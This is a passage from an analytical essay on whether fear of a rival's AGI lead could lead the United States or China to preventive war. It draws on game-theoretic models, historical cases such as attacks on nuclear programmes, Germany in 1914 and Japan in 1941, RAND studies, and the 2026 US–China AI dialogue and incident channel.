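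If Chinese developers concentrate on applications because Beijing doubts that AGI would be decisive, then Beijing has little motive for preventive war. If they do so because they lack chips, Beijing may already worry about AGI but be unable to pursue it as fast as it would like. The most dangerous case would be if China lacked chips and Beijing strongly believed AGI would be decisive, because it would then have little hope of getting AGI first.

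China's treatment of American chips counts against this more worrying reading. In 2025 Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, which Washington had just allowed back on sale, and encouraged Chinese alternatives. If the officials had expected American AGI to decide the competition within a few years, they would have had good reason to let companies buy every useful chip they could. Their choice makes more sense if they expected a long competition in which independence from American suppliers would matter more than a few months of progress.

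Mueller offers another reason Beijing might stay calm. China could choose to be a "fast follower" that lets American companies develop AGI first, then copies what works and puts it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. A fast-follower strategy would rely on espionage rather than military force, since attacking American laboratories would disrupt the research China hoped to copy. But the strategy assumes that a follower can catch up, and Beijing would have to abandon it if a sudden intelligence explosion made that impossible.

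### Chinese statements in 2026

More recent statements show greater ambition. In a July 2026 speech, Xi presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, according to *Red Kraken*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS interprets the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race.

That interpretation goes further than the description supports. A country can try to lead a global order by writing rules, selling cheap models and helping poorer countries adopt them. These steps would increase China's influence, and the United States might well object, but they don't require superintelligence or imply that Xi fears an American one. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, still thought China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

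Chinese experts write about the danger of falling behind in AI. A publication from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, acknowledges AI's economic and military importance and says that no major power wants to be left behind. It also argues that AI creates risks no country can manage alone, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that China and the United States should discuss AI safety in high-level talks.

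Scholars at CISS often take part in exchanges with foreign experts, so the publication may show what influential Chinese people want Americans to hear as well as what they think. Even so, it gives no sign that China is running out of time to act. It would be strange for scholars who expected China's lasting subordination to emphasise cooperation on safety, unless they also wanted the talks to slow the Americans down.

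Public evidence can't rule out a more fearful private debate in Beijing. China's 1999 debate about American power was unusually open, yet foreigners still needed time to reconstruct it. But Beijing's public statements, spending priorities and treatment of foreign chips all suggest that it resents American efforts to hold it back and does not yet act as though it expects an AI lead to become permanent.

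American belief in a decisive AI race may therefore be stronger than Chinese belief, at least in public. Most writers on preventive attack worry about China striking a leading United States, but for now the United States is both ahead and the one talking most about winning. This makes it more important that Burdette and Demelash thought a war to preserve an AGI monopoly was more likely than a war to prevent one.

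### What a change of belief would look like

A change in how leaders see AI would probably show in decisions that require a government to sacrifice something before it showed in speeches. The table lists some decisions that would be hard to explain if leaders still saw AI as an important but ordinary technology.

| Government | Conduct so far | Conduct that would suggest a new belief |
|---|---|---|
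| United States | Supports open-weight models | Forbids companies to publish their most capable models |
| United States | Sells China some advanced chips | Ends all such sales and accepts the loss of revenue |
| United States | Leaves development to competing companies | Moves the leading projects to guarded government sites |
| China | Asks for easier export controls | Offers major concessions in return for limits on American AI training |
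| China | Spreads AI through the economy | Pools scarce chips in one national AGI project |
| China | Has discouraged some purchases of American chips | Tries to obtain every available chip, whatever the cost |

Most of these decisions could have another explanation. Washington might ban open-weight models because it feared that terrorists would use them to make biological weapons. A Chinese national project might be ordinary industrial policy. Several such decisions within a few months would be much stronger evidence, especially if the government also began urgent work to protect its nuclear command systems from AI-assisted attack. That work would suggest that it feared for its nuclear deterrent as well as its market share.

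The most informative evidence might stay secret, as most of the Kennedy administration's planning against the Chinese bomb did. Outsiders may learn that a government's beliefs have changed only after it has started to act on them.

### How disbelief could end suddenly

Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may neglect the danger of losing control of AI. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, their disbelief may also make preventive war less likely, because a government won't risk a nuclear war to stop something it doesn't think will happen.

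The small model helps to show why this protection could disappear quickly. Suppose a state thinks there is some probability, b, that its rival's AI lead will be decisive and reduce its own chance of winning a later war to zero. Otherwise its chance stays at 50 percent. With the same values as before (a total stake of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9), it prefers to fight now if

(5 − c) × (0.1 + 0.9b) > 1

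where c is again the cost of war.

| Cost of war (c) | Belief in a decisive lead needed before war looks better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 percent |
| 2 | 26 percent |
| 3 | 44 percent |
| 3.5 | 63 percent |
| 4 | No belief is strong enough |

If the loss from war is 3, a government will keep the peace unless it puts the probability of a lasting AI lead above 44 percent. It will behave the same way at 40 percent as at 5 percent, so an observer watching for a steady rise in hostility might see nothing until the government's estimate passes that threshold.

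A little news could push a government across that line. Suppose it first puts the chance that the rival's lead will be decisive at 5 percent, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the lead will be decisive as if it will not. Its estimate should rise to about 34 percent. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, should raise it to about 84 percent. The first might be a report that the rival's AI systems had begun to do most of their own research, and the second a breakthrough in finding submarines.

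The change would be less neat than in the model, because ministers would disagree about the evidence and many would doubt their own intelligence agencies. Losses from a full nuclear war would also exceed 4 on this scale in almost any dispute, so the calculation applies mainly to attacks that a government expects to stay limited.

Gradual progress might even calm leaders. If AI improved greatly every year and no country came to dominate the others, they could get used to alarming predictions and stop reacting to them. Kreps's uncertain period might then pass without a crisis, but leaders who had stopped reacting could be unprepared if an intelligence explosion did begin.

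Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AGI will be enormously powerful may make an attack more likely, but staying quiet means hoping that AGI will turn out to be stabilising. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise think that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race and creates serious risks.

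Staying quiet about AGI is probably the worse choice, because advances in AI could convince leaders to take it seriously during a crisis, when they have little time to think and may hear only that their rival is about to win. Leaders who learn about AGI earlier can also learn Fearon's reasons for thinking that their nuclear weapons would still protect them, much as Robert Johnson's studies gave officials in 1964 reasons to doubt their first fears.

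## How often fear of a rival's rise has ended in attack

If leaders in Washington or Beijing came to fear the other's lasting AI lead, the peaceful endings of the 1999 and 2001 crises would be weak evidence of what they would do next. Cases in which a government feared a rival's growth would be better evidence, but they are few, and historians disagree about several of them. In most of the clear cases, the target was far weaker than the United States or China.

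### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The largest set of cases involves nuclear weapons. Levy argues that even a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it crosses an important military threshold, and his clearest example is a state acquiring its first nuclear weapon. AGI might be another such threshold.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They define an attack as the use of force against a weapons programme to delay the bomb, and they include only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, writes that states have targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941.

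Many of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies sabotaged a heavy-water plant in Norway to slow Germany's nuclear research, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. These cases show that states already at war will attack nuclear sites, but not that they would start a war to do so. Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are better evidence, because Israel was not fighting a wider war with either country at the time.

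Counting nuclear programmes instead of raids gives a rough idea of how often a government that considers an attack carries it out. Rivals have attacked the programmes of at least four countries: Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran. They seriously considered attacking at least three others but held back: China's in 1963–64, Pakistan's in the 1980s and North Korea's in 1994. That is four of seven, although the true share is probably lower because abandoned plans are the easiest to keep secret. Roughly thirty states have explored nuclear weapons at some time, and the four whose programmes were attacked make up about 13 percent of them.

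Fuhrmann and Kreps expected a country to be more likely to attack another, or seriously consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, the target's government was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies were opposed. The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the data are consistent with anything from a modest effect to a very large one. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same estimate, which confirms the calculation but not the judgments about which plans were serious enough to count.

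Fuhrmann and Kreps's most worrying finding for an AGI crisis is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation explained why states held back from attacking. States accepted substantial consequences when they thought a particular country's bomb would be a serious threat. But none of the targets could have retaliated with a nuclear weapon, so the finding doesn't show whether the prospect of losing several cities would stop an attacker.

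### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could build a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. President Trump said the American aim was to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

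Israel's attack on Iran was preventive by the definitions used here, though Israeli officials called it preemptive, because the danger they described was a weapon that Iran did not yet have. American intelligence had reported that March that Iran was not building one. Israel also had an unusual kind of closing window, because in 2024 it had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah, and Iran could be expected to rebuild both.

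The war of 2026 is harder to classify because American leaders again named the nuclear programme but also spoke about Iran's missiles and its government. A state may want to destroy a rival's missiles because of what they can do now, and to remove its government because of decades of hostility, without fearing the rival's rise. The nuclear motive was probably real, but it was one of several.

Robert Johnson warned in 1964 that attacking China's nuclear plants would delay its nuclear programme by only a few years. The United States bombed Iran and was at war with it again within a year. A single strike on a rival's data centres may not end its pursuit of AGI either.

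### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Attacks by one great power on another would more closely resemble a US–China war. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 are among the cases that writers on preventive war cite most often.

German leaders almost certainly feared Russia's growth. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that the army's chief of staff had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about whether this fear led Germany to choose war. Levy follows Fritz Fischer, who thought German leaders wanted a war with Russia. If Fischer was right, Germany fought a preventive war in 1914. If the civilian leaders were instead counting on Russia to stay out, the preventive motive only made that risk seem more acceptable.

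Japan had the clearer deadline. In the summer of 1941 the United States stopped selling it oil, and Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Japanese naval planners also knew that the United States had begun an enormous shipbuilding programme. They thought their fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American one in late 1941 and would be only about 30 percent as strong by 1944.

The main dispute over 1941 is about what caused Japan's decline. Washington imposed the oil embargo because Japan was conquering China and had just moved into southern Indochina. Japan could probably have regained access to oil by withdrawing, which makes the attack look like part of a war of conquest. But no Japanese concession was likely to stop American shipbuilding. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it seized the oil of the Dutch East Indies, not to halt America's industrial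 growth, which it could not reach. Its closing window was for taking territory, as China's was over Taiwan in 1995.

The oil embargo on Japan is a worrying but imperfect precedent for controls on advanced chips. Both deny a rival something it needs to keep up. However, Japan's navy would have stopped moving without oil, while a Chinese company without the newest chips can train a smaller model or pay more to train the same one.

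### Whether anyone has attacked a nuclear-armed state to stop its rise

States have attacked nuclear powers several times. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 to recover land. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991, some towards its reactor at Dimona, mainly to draw Israel into the Gulf War and split the coalition against Iraq. Ukraine struck Russian bombers in 2025 because Russia was using them against Ukrainian cities. None of these attackers was trying to stop a nuclear power from growing stronger.

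The nearest exception is China's entry into the Korean War. The United States had nuclear weapons in 1950, and Mao acted partly because he feared a stronger American position later. But his forces fought American troops in Korea and did not attack the United States itself. The United States also had only a few hundred bombs then, and no missiles that could reach China from American soil. A strike on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be a much larger step than China's intervention in Korea.

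The absence of attacks is encouraging but weak evidence, because governments have had few occasions to attack. Five rivalries come to mind in which a state worried about the further growth of a nuclear power: the United States facing the Soviet Union after 1949, the United States and the Soviet Union each facing China after 1964, India facing Pakistan, and the United States facing North Korea. Even if each had carried a 45 percent chance of a preventive attack, there would have been a 5 percent chance of none. The real risk was surely much lower than 45 percent, but the reason to think so is the danger of nuclear retaliation, and the absence of attacks in five cases adds little further evidence.

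### Why secrecy matters and weak states are the usual targets

A state usually has to decide to build the weapons that will make it stronger, but the small model of preventive war treats the shift in power as a given. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs about how much that decision matters.

Suppose a state is considering a weapons programme and its rival can see what it decides. If the programme would shift power a great deal, the rival will attack as soon as the programme starts. The state can foresee this, so it doesn't start, and there is no war. If the rival can't see the decision, the state may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them once it is too late to attack. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

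A rival needs less suspicion to attack a weak state than a strong one. Suppose that a successful secret programme would do the rival 10 units of harm, and that attacking always stops the programme but does the rival 2 units of harm. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the rival thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the programme exists. If it always attacked at just that level of suspicion, and its estimates were accurate, four in five of its attacks would hit states that had no programme. Attacking a weak state might do the rival only 0.5 units of harm, so any suspicion above 5 percent would be enough. Attacking a nuclear power could do it more than 10 units of harm, so an attack would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain that the programme existed.

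Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the United States attacked a much weaker country on ambiguous evidence and then found no active nuclear weapons programme. Their account also explains why so many of the states attacked over nuclear programmes have been weak, since attackers needed less proof to attack them.

AI only partly fits this theory. American and Chinese companies announce their largest data centres and investments in public, yet neither government has attacked the other's, and neither has been frightened into stopping. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the most likely reasons are that leaders don't expect a large enough shift in power or think an attack would do too much harm to their own side. Companies can much more easily hide what they have achieved inside those data centres.

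### War before and after a new weapon spreads

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study this second kind of secrecy, in which everybody knows that a rival is working on a weapon but not how close it is to having one. In their model, two states bargain over a stream of benefits. In each period, say a year, a state without the new weapon has some chance of obtaining it, and only war can prevent this.

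Suppose that one state has the weapon and its rival does not. The owner attacks if

p₁ − c + (d/(1 − d)) × λ × (p₁ − p₂) > 1 + (d/(1 − d)) × λ × (c + k)

where p₁ is the owner's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, p₂ is its chance once both have it, λ is the rival's chance of getting the weapon in any year, and d is again the discount factor. The costs of war to the owner and the rival are c and k, and both states go on paying them every year.

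With d at 0.9, p₁ at 0.9, p₂ at 0.5 and both costs at 0.1, the owner attacks if the rival has more than an 11 percent chance of getting the weapon each year. Below that, the owner prefers to enjoy its monopoly and put off the costs of war. If both costs rise to 0.2, the owner never attacks, because war then destroys as much as the monopoly is worth.

A rival's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances, so a state that already has the weapon and means to attack may wait until the rival is close, and may then wait too long. Bas and Coe think this partly explains why the United States did not fight to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that included the words "drop one on Stalin", but American leaders expected the Soviet Union to need many more years to build a bomb than it did. It tested one in 1949. Some historians give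 more weight to moral doubts and to America's lack of readiness for another war.

War can also come before either side has the weapon. With the same numbers, suppose that one state has a 5 percent chance of getting it each year, its rival has a 30 percent chance, and both expect whoever gets it first to attack the other. The state that is behind does better to fight at once. If their chances are equal, neither has a reason to. Bas and Coe's example is the Six-Day War of 1967. They think Egypt's fear of Israel's nuclear programme helped cause it, but acknowledge that this interpretation is controversial.

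Bas and Coe also write that war can occur when both sides have the new technology. In their main model, however, two sides that both have it can always find a settlement, because no further shift in power is coming. The claim seems to depend on another new weapon being on the way, a possibility they leave to an appendix. AI may well fit that case, since a country that matches its rival's best system this year could still fear next year's.

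The two theories disagree about openness. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, openness keeps the peace because a state gives up on building a weapon if its rival can see the decision to build it. In Bas and Coe's model, the state keeps building, so openness calms the rival only while progress is slow. Proof that the weapon is nearly ready gives the rival its strongest reason to attack. Bas and Coe's model is probably closer to an AGI race, since governments and companies are already pursuing advanced AI openly. This is another reason to doubt Kreps's case for openness.

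More reassuringly, Bas and Coe argue that states are less likely to fight before anyone has a weapon if they can't predict what the next important technology will be or who will get it. Leaders who are unsure what AGI would do are in roughly that position now.

### The RAND study of AGI

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of theory directly to AGI. They start with four variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely, which Clark quotes in his newsletter:

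- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems

They use "conflict" to mean either a war or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger. They examined three scenarios in which the pressure for preventive action might lead to war, and concluded that war is unlikely and that a state is more likely to attack to keep an AGI monopoly than to prevent one.

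The probability came out low because it depends on leaders holding three beliefs at once. In their account, leaders might gamble on war if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they could stop it by force without causing a general war. If leaders had a one in three chance of holding each belief, and the three were independent, they would hold all of them less than 4 percent of the time. The beliefs aren't independent, because a government that expects the worst from AGI may also expect the worst from its rival, and may convince itself that a strike would stay limited. But whatever leaders think of AGI, they would find it hard to believe that they could attack a nuclear power without causing a general war.

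The conclusion about monopoly is less obvious, but the four variables suggest an explanation:

| Variable | Attack to stop a rival's monopoly | Attack to keep one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Uncertain, since nobody has seen AGI at work | Clearer, since the attacker already has AGI |
| Chance that the attack works | Doubtful against a leader with many sites and copies | Better if AGI helps to find and disable targets |
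| Cost | Very high against a strong nuclear power | Lower if AGI protects the attacker, but still high if the rival has nuclear weapons |
| Conflict seems inevitable | Depends on the leader's intentions | Depends on what the rival would do with AGI |

The American nuclear monopoly is the best historical test, and it counts against expecting an attack, since the United States let the monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union. But Truman thought the monopoly would last for years. Chinese models are some three to nine months behind American ones, so an American government that had AGI would expect to lose its monopoly soon, which is when the owner attacks in Bas and Coe's model. That government would have a more urgent motive than Truman had. It would also have a much better reason not to attack, because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none during the American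 monopoly.

Both conclusions rest on judgement. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* takes its variables from established theory and uses scenarios to apply them in a disciplined way, but its rating of "low" is not based on a count of past cases. Other informed people disagree. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes estimates of preventive conflict over AI as varying dramatically. It places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and an article by Burdette and three other colleagues at the low extreme.

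Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory and reaches a gloomier result. It treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a first strike makes the race even less stable. This result is more compatible with Burdette and Demelash than it seems, because two countries can sabotage each other's computers for years without going to war. It also depends on the model's assumed payoffs. Slightly different payoffs, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, make mutual restraint stable.

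Burdette and Demelash think governments can lower the risk by making an attack less likely to work. If AGI depends on enormous data centres, they recommend spreading these out, hardening them and building spares, so that no small group of sites is essential. They also expect less danger if AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, because a country that is behind would think it had time to catch up.

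### How the estimate changes with the reference class

The cases so far give very different base rates, depending on which of them a forecaster thinks an AGI crisis would resemble.

| Reference class | Cases | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China crises of 1995–96, 1999 and 2001 | 3 | 0 | 0 percent |
| Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 | 2 | 2 | 100 percent |
| Those two, Korea in 1950 and four cases of restraint | 7 | 3 | 43 percent |
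| Nuclear programmes that a rival attacked or seriously considered attacking | 7 | 4 | 57 percent |
| All states that explored nuclear weapons | About 30 | 4 | 13 percent |
| Rivalries with a nuclear power whose further growth caused alarm | 5 | 0 | 0 percent |

The four cases of restraint are Britain facing Germany in the mid-1930s, the United States facing the Soviet bomb before 1949 and the Chinese bomb in 1963–64, and the Soviet Union facing China in 1969. The 100 percent figure leaves these cases out and counts only the wars, which are what people remember. The 43 percent figure is fragile too, because historians dispute the motive in all three cases that ended in attack, and a strict reader could exclude all three and arrive at zero.

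No class of past cases closely matches a crisis over an AGI lead. The nuclear programmes that rivals bombed belonged to countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan decided to attack before nuclear weapons existed. The nuclear-armed rivals whose growth caused alarm were not about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. An AGI crisis might involve both a target that could destroy the attacker's cities and a larger shift in power than in any of these cases.

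A forecaster can combine the classes, but the estimate then depends mostly on how they are weighted. None of the five cases with nuclear-armed rivals ended in attack, but that does not mean there is no risk, so suppose the true rate for that class is 5 percent and the rate among great powers generally is 43 percent. Giving the nuclear-armed class 80 percent of the weight yields an estimate of about 13 percent, while equal weights yield 24 percent. The argument about AGI and nuclear deterrence determines how much weight the nuclear-armed class deserves, so it matters more to the forecast than further work on counting cases.

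These figures are also conditional. They estimate the chance of an attack once a government seriously fears its rival's rise, while Burdette and Demelash's "low" also factors in how likely that fear is to arise. If the fear had a one in five chance of arising over the next decade, a 24 percent estimate would imply about a 5 percent chance of an attack in that period. So a forecaster can agree with them that war is unlikely and still expect a real crisis to be very dangerous.

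Including sabotage would also change the count. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, and no war followed. An AI programme has many more targets for sabotage, and some of the attacks might never become public. A forecast for an AGI crisis should therefore estimate covert sabotage and open attack separately, and give sabotage a much higher probability.

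## Which ways of ending past crises would work in a crisis over AGI

A crisis over AGI could begin with suspected sabotage and two governments giving different accounts of what happened. Diplomats know how to end such a crisis with methods that can settle a grievance or correct a mistake, but most of these methods do very little to reduce fear of a rival's future power.

### What the old tools do

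Apologies, payments, envoys and the return of people or property settle grievances. They were enough in 1999 and 2001, when the disputes were mostly about past events.

Vague wording can also help end a crisis. The EP-3 letter let each government give its own public a different account, which did little harm because nobody had to act on the wording afterwards. But vagueness would be a defect in a promise about future AI development. If both governments agreed to pause "dangerous" training but understood the word differently, each would soon accuse the other of cheating.

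Hotlines and notifications correct mistakes when one side knows a reassuring fact that the other doesn't, but the other side has to answer the phone and believe what it hears. Jiang refused Clinton's first calls after the Belgrade bombing in 1999, and China never accepted the American explanation of the bombing. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart during the 2023 balloon incident.

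Some older settlements did change future power, such as the territorial compensation that European states once allowed their rivals. In 1962 the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by shipping its missiles home, and sailors uncovered them on deck so that American aircraft could count them. Outsiders can see land and missiles, but an AI model is a set of files, and a government that deleted one copy could not prove it had kept no others.

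### Six months from AGI

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company is about six months from AGI. A week later, a fire at the company's largest data centre kills two technicians, and the FBI arrests a visiting Chinese engineer. Washington suspects sabotage. Beijing denies it and demands the engineer's release.

| Tool | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous apology | Beijing could express sorrow for the deaths without admitting responsibility | The company repairs the building and gets closer to AGI |
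| Compensation | It could pay the families and cover the damage | No payment makes up for lasting subordination |
| Return of the engineer | It would calm the Chinese public | China's leaders would still expect to fall behind |
| Envoy | He could explain American intentions in private | He cannot bind the next president |
| Hotline or notification | It could show that the fire was an electrical fault, or that the intelligence report was wrong | If the report is right, an honest answer confirms it |

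Even correcting a mistaken report could be difficult. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a report of a hidden American project is right, and asks Washington. An American government with nothing to hide would deny the report, but one hiding a project would probably deny it too. If a government hiding a project would do so nine times out of ten, a denial should lower Beijing's estimate only to about 57 percent. If an inspection with an 80 percent chance of finding a real project found nothing, that should lower the estimate from 60 percent to about 23 percent. A hotline therefore works best for facts that the other side can check for itself.

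If the report is right, the two governments might still settle their dispute over the fire within weeks. That would be worth doing, because a government already thinking about an attack could use the fire to justify one. But China's leaders would then know they had five months left. Agreeing on compensation might also take longer than five months, since negotiators needed seven to agree on all the payments for the Belgrade bombing.

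### The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a tool for correcting mistakes about AI. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

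The two governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise match almost word for word. As with the EP-3 letter, each government could publish the wording it liked. The difference is harmless here.

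The vagueness about incidents matters more. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

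The two governments also did not announce any limits on training, inspections of data centres or promises about how the leading country would use its lead. Washington did not want the talks to go that far. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

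Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech before the meeting, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

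The main result on AI was a pledge about military decisions. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. AsiaOne's account mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear how far either has progressed. The leaders will have another chance to discuss them at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

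The channel addresses mistakes, so in the scenario it would be most useful on the day of the fire, when neither government knew whether it was an accident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that carries only information and covers shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties. Governments would use other channels for hostile acts by states. This is sensible, since neither side would report its own sabotage, but the two governments would stop using the channel to discuss the fire once Washington decided that China had set it.

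The Shenzhen pledge has a similar limit. It makes an AI system less likely to start a war by itself, but a human leader could still order a preventive attack.

American policy gave China little reassurance about future power. In June, Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent repeated that American laboratories had to keep their lead. A Chinese official who feared permanent inferiority would probably give these restrictions and statements more weight than the new channel.

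The dialogue could become more useful. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. The maritime agreement dates from 1998, which suggests that such a forum could last, but it did not prevent the EP-3 collision, so it gives less reason to expect that a forum would help with crises.

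Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will get "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds. Brookings expects the dialogue to reach red lines and limits on releasing models only after the two sides have gradually built confidence. Both are probably right, but a government that thought it had six months would not wait for new agencies or for confidence to build. Exchanging testing methods may be the most valuable early step, because the two governments would need to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities before they could limit them.

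### Protect, threaten or reassure

In RAND's collection on the AGI race, Mueller discusses three broad ways to discourage a preventive attack. The leading state can protect its AI programme so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation severe enough to outweigh the benefits of an attack, or reassure its rival that an attack is unnecessary.

The earlier estimate of when a limited attack looks better than waiting can show each strategy's effect. It started with a state that saw an 80 percent chance of subordination and a 50 percent chance that an attack would end the threat. The last two columns give the highest risk of nuclear war that this state would accept.

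| Strategy | What changes | If nuclear war is as bad as subordination | If nuclear war is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 67 percent | 15 percent |
| Protect | The chance that an attack works falls to 10 percent | 29 percent | 4 percent |
| Reassure | The chance of subordination falls to 20 percent | 11 percent | 3 percent |
| Protect and reassure | Both fall | 2 percent | Under 1 percent |
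| Threaten | The rival expects a higher risk of nuclear war | 67 percent | 15 percent |

Threats work by raising the expected risk above the limit, which is hard if the limit is 67 percent. They can also backfire, because a rival that already doubts the leader's intentions may take a threat as proof of hostility.

Protection is more dependable, but it takes time and could itself prompt an attack. A company may need years to spread out and harden its data centres, and a rival that sees the work begin may decide to attack before it is finished.

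### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines reassurance with protection and rejects the threats of sabotage on which MAIM depends. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure harder to damage.

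He considers this last element the most important. He argues that the Cold War superpowers never fought each other directly because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, and he wants the same to be true of attacks that use or target AI.

The proposal depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. If an intelligence explosion happened instead, the promises would come under pressure when they mattered most. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change leaders' calculations, and that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to be enough. But he argues that resilience would absorb much of the shock even then.

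That answer is fairly good for the country that has prepared, but it leaves a problem with "mutual" restraint. Mazarr wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind. The United States is ahead, though, and the danger comes from China's fear of falling behind. For restraint to be fully mutual, Washington would have to let China stay close, which the chip controls are meant to prevent.

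An American promise not to attack Chinese laboratories would still be worth something to China, especially if Burdette and Demelash are right about the danger of a war to keep an AGI monopoly. It would therefore be a promise to let China catch up, if China could trust it.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires less trust. A country that followed it would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The aim is to avoid disaster however AGI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

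The strategy is very attractive because a government can carry it out alone, without having to verify anyone's restraint. But it works only if countermeasures arrive in time, and a state facing a much faster rival might find each defence out of date before its forces could use it. Fearon's arguments partly address this problem, since a large and varied nuclear force would give a country time to adapt even if its conventional defences lagged.

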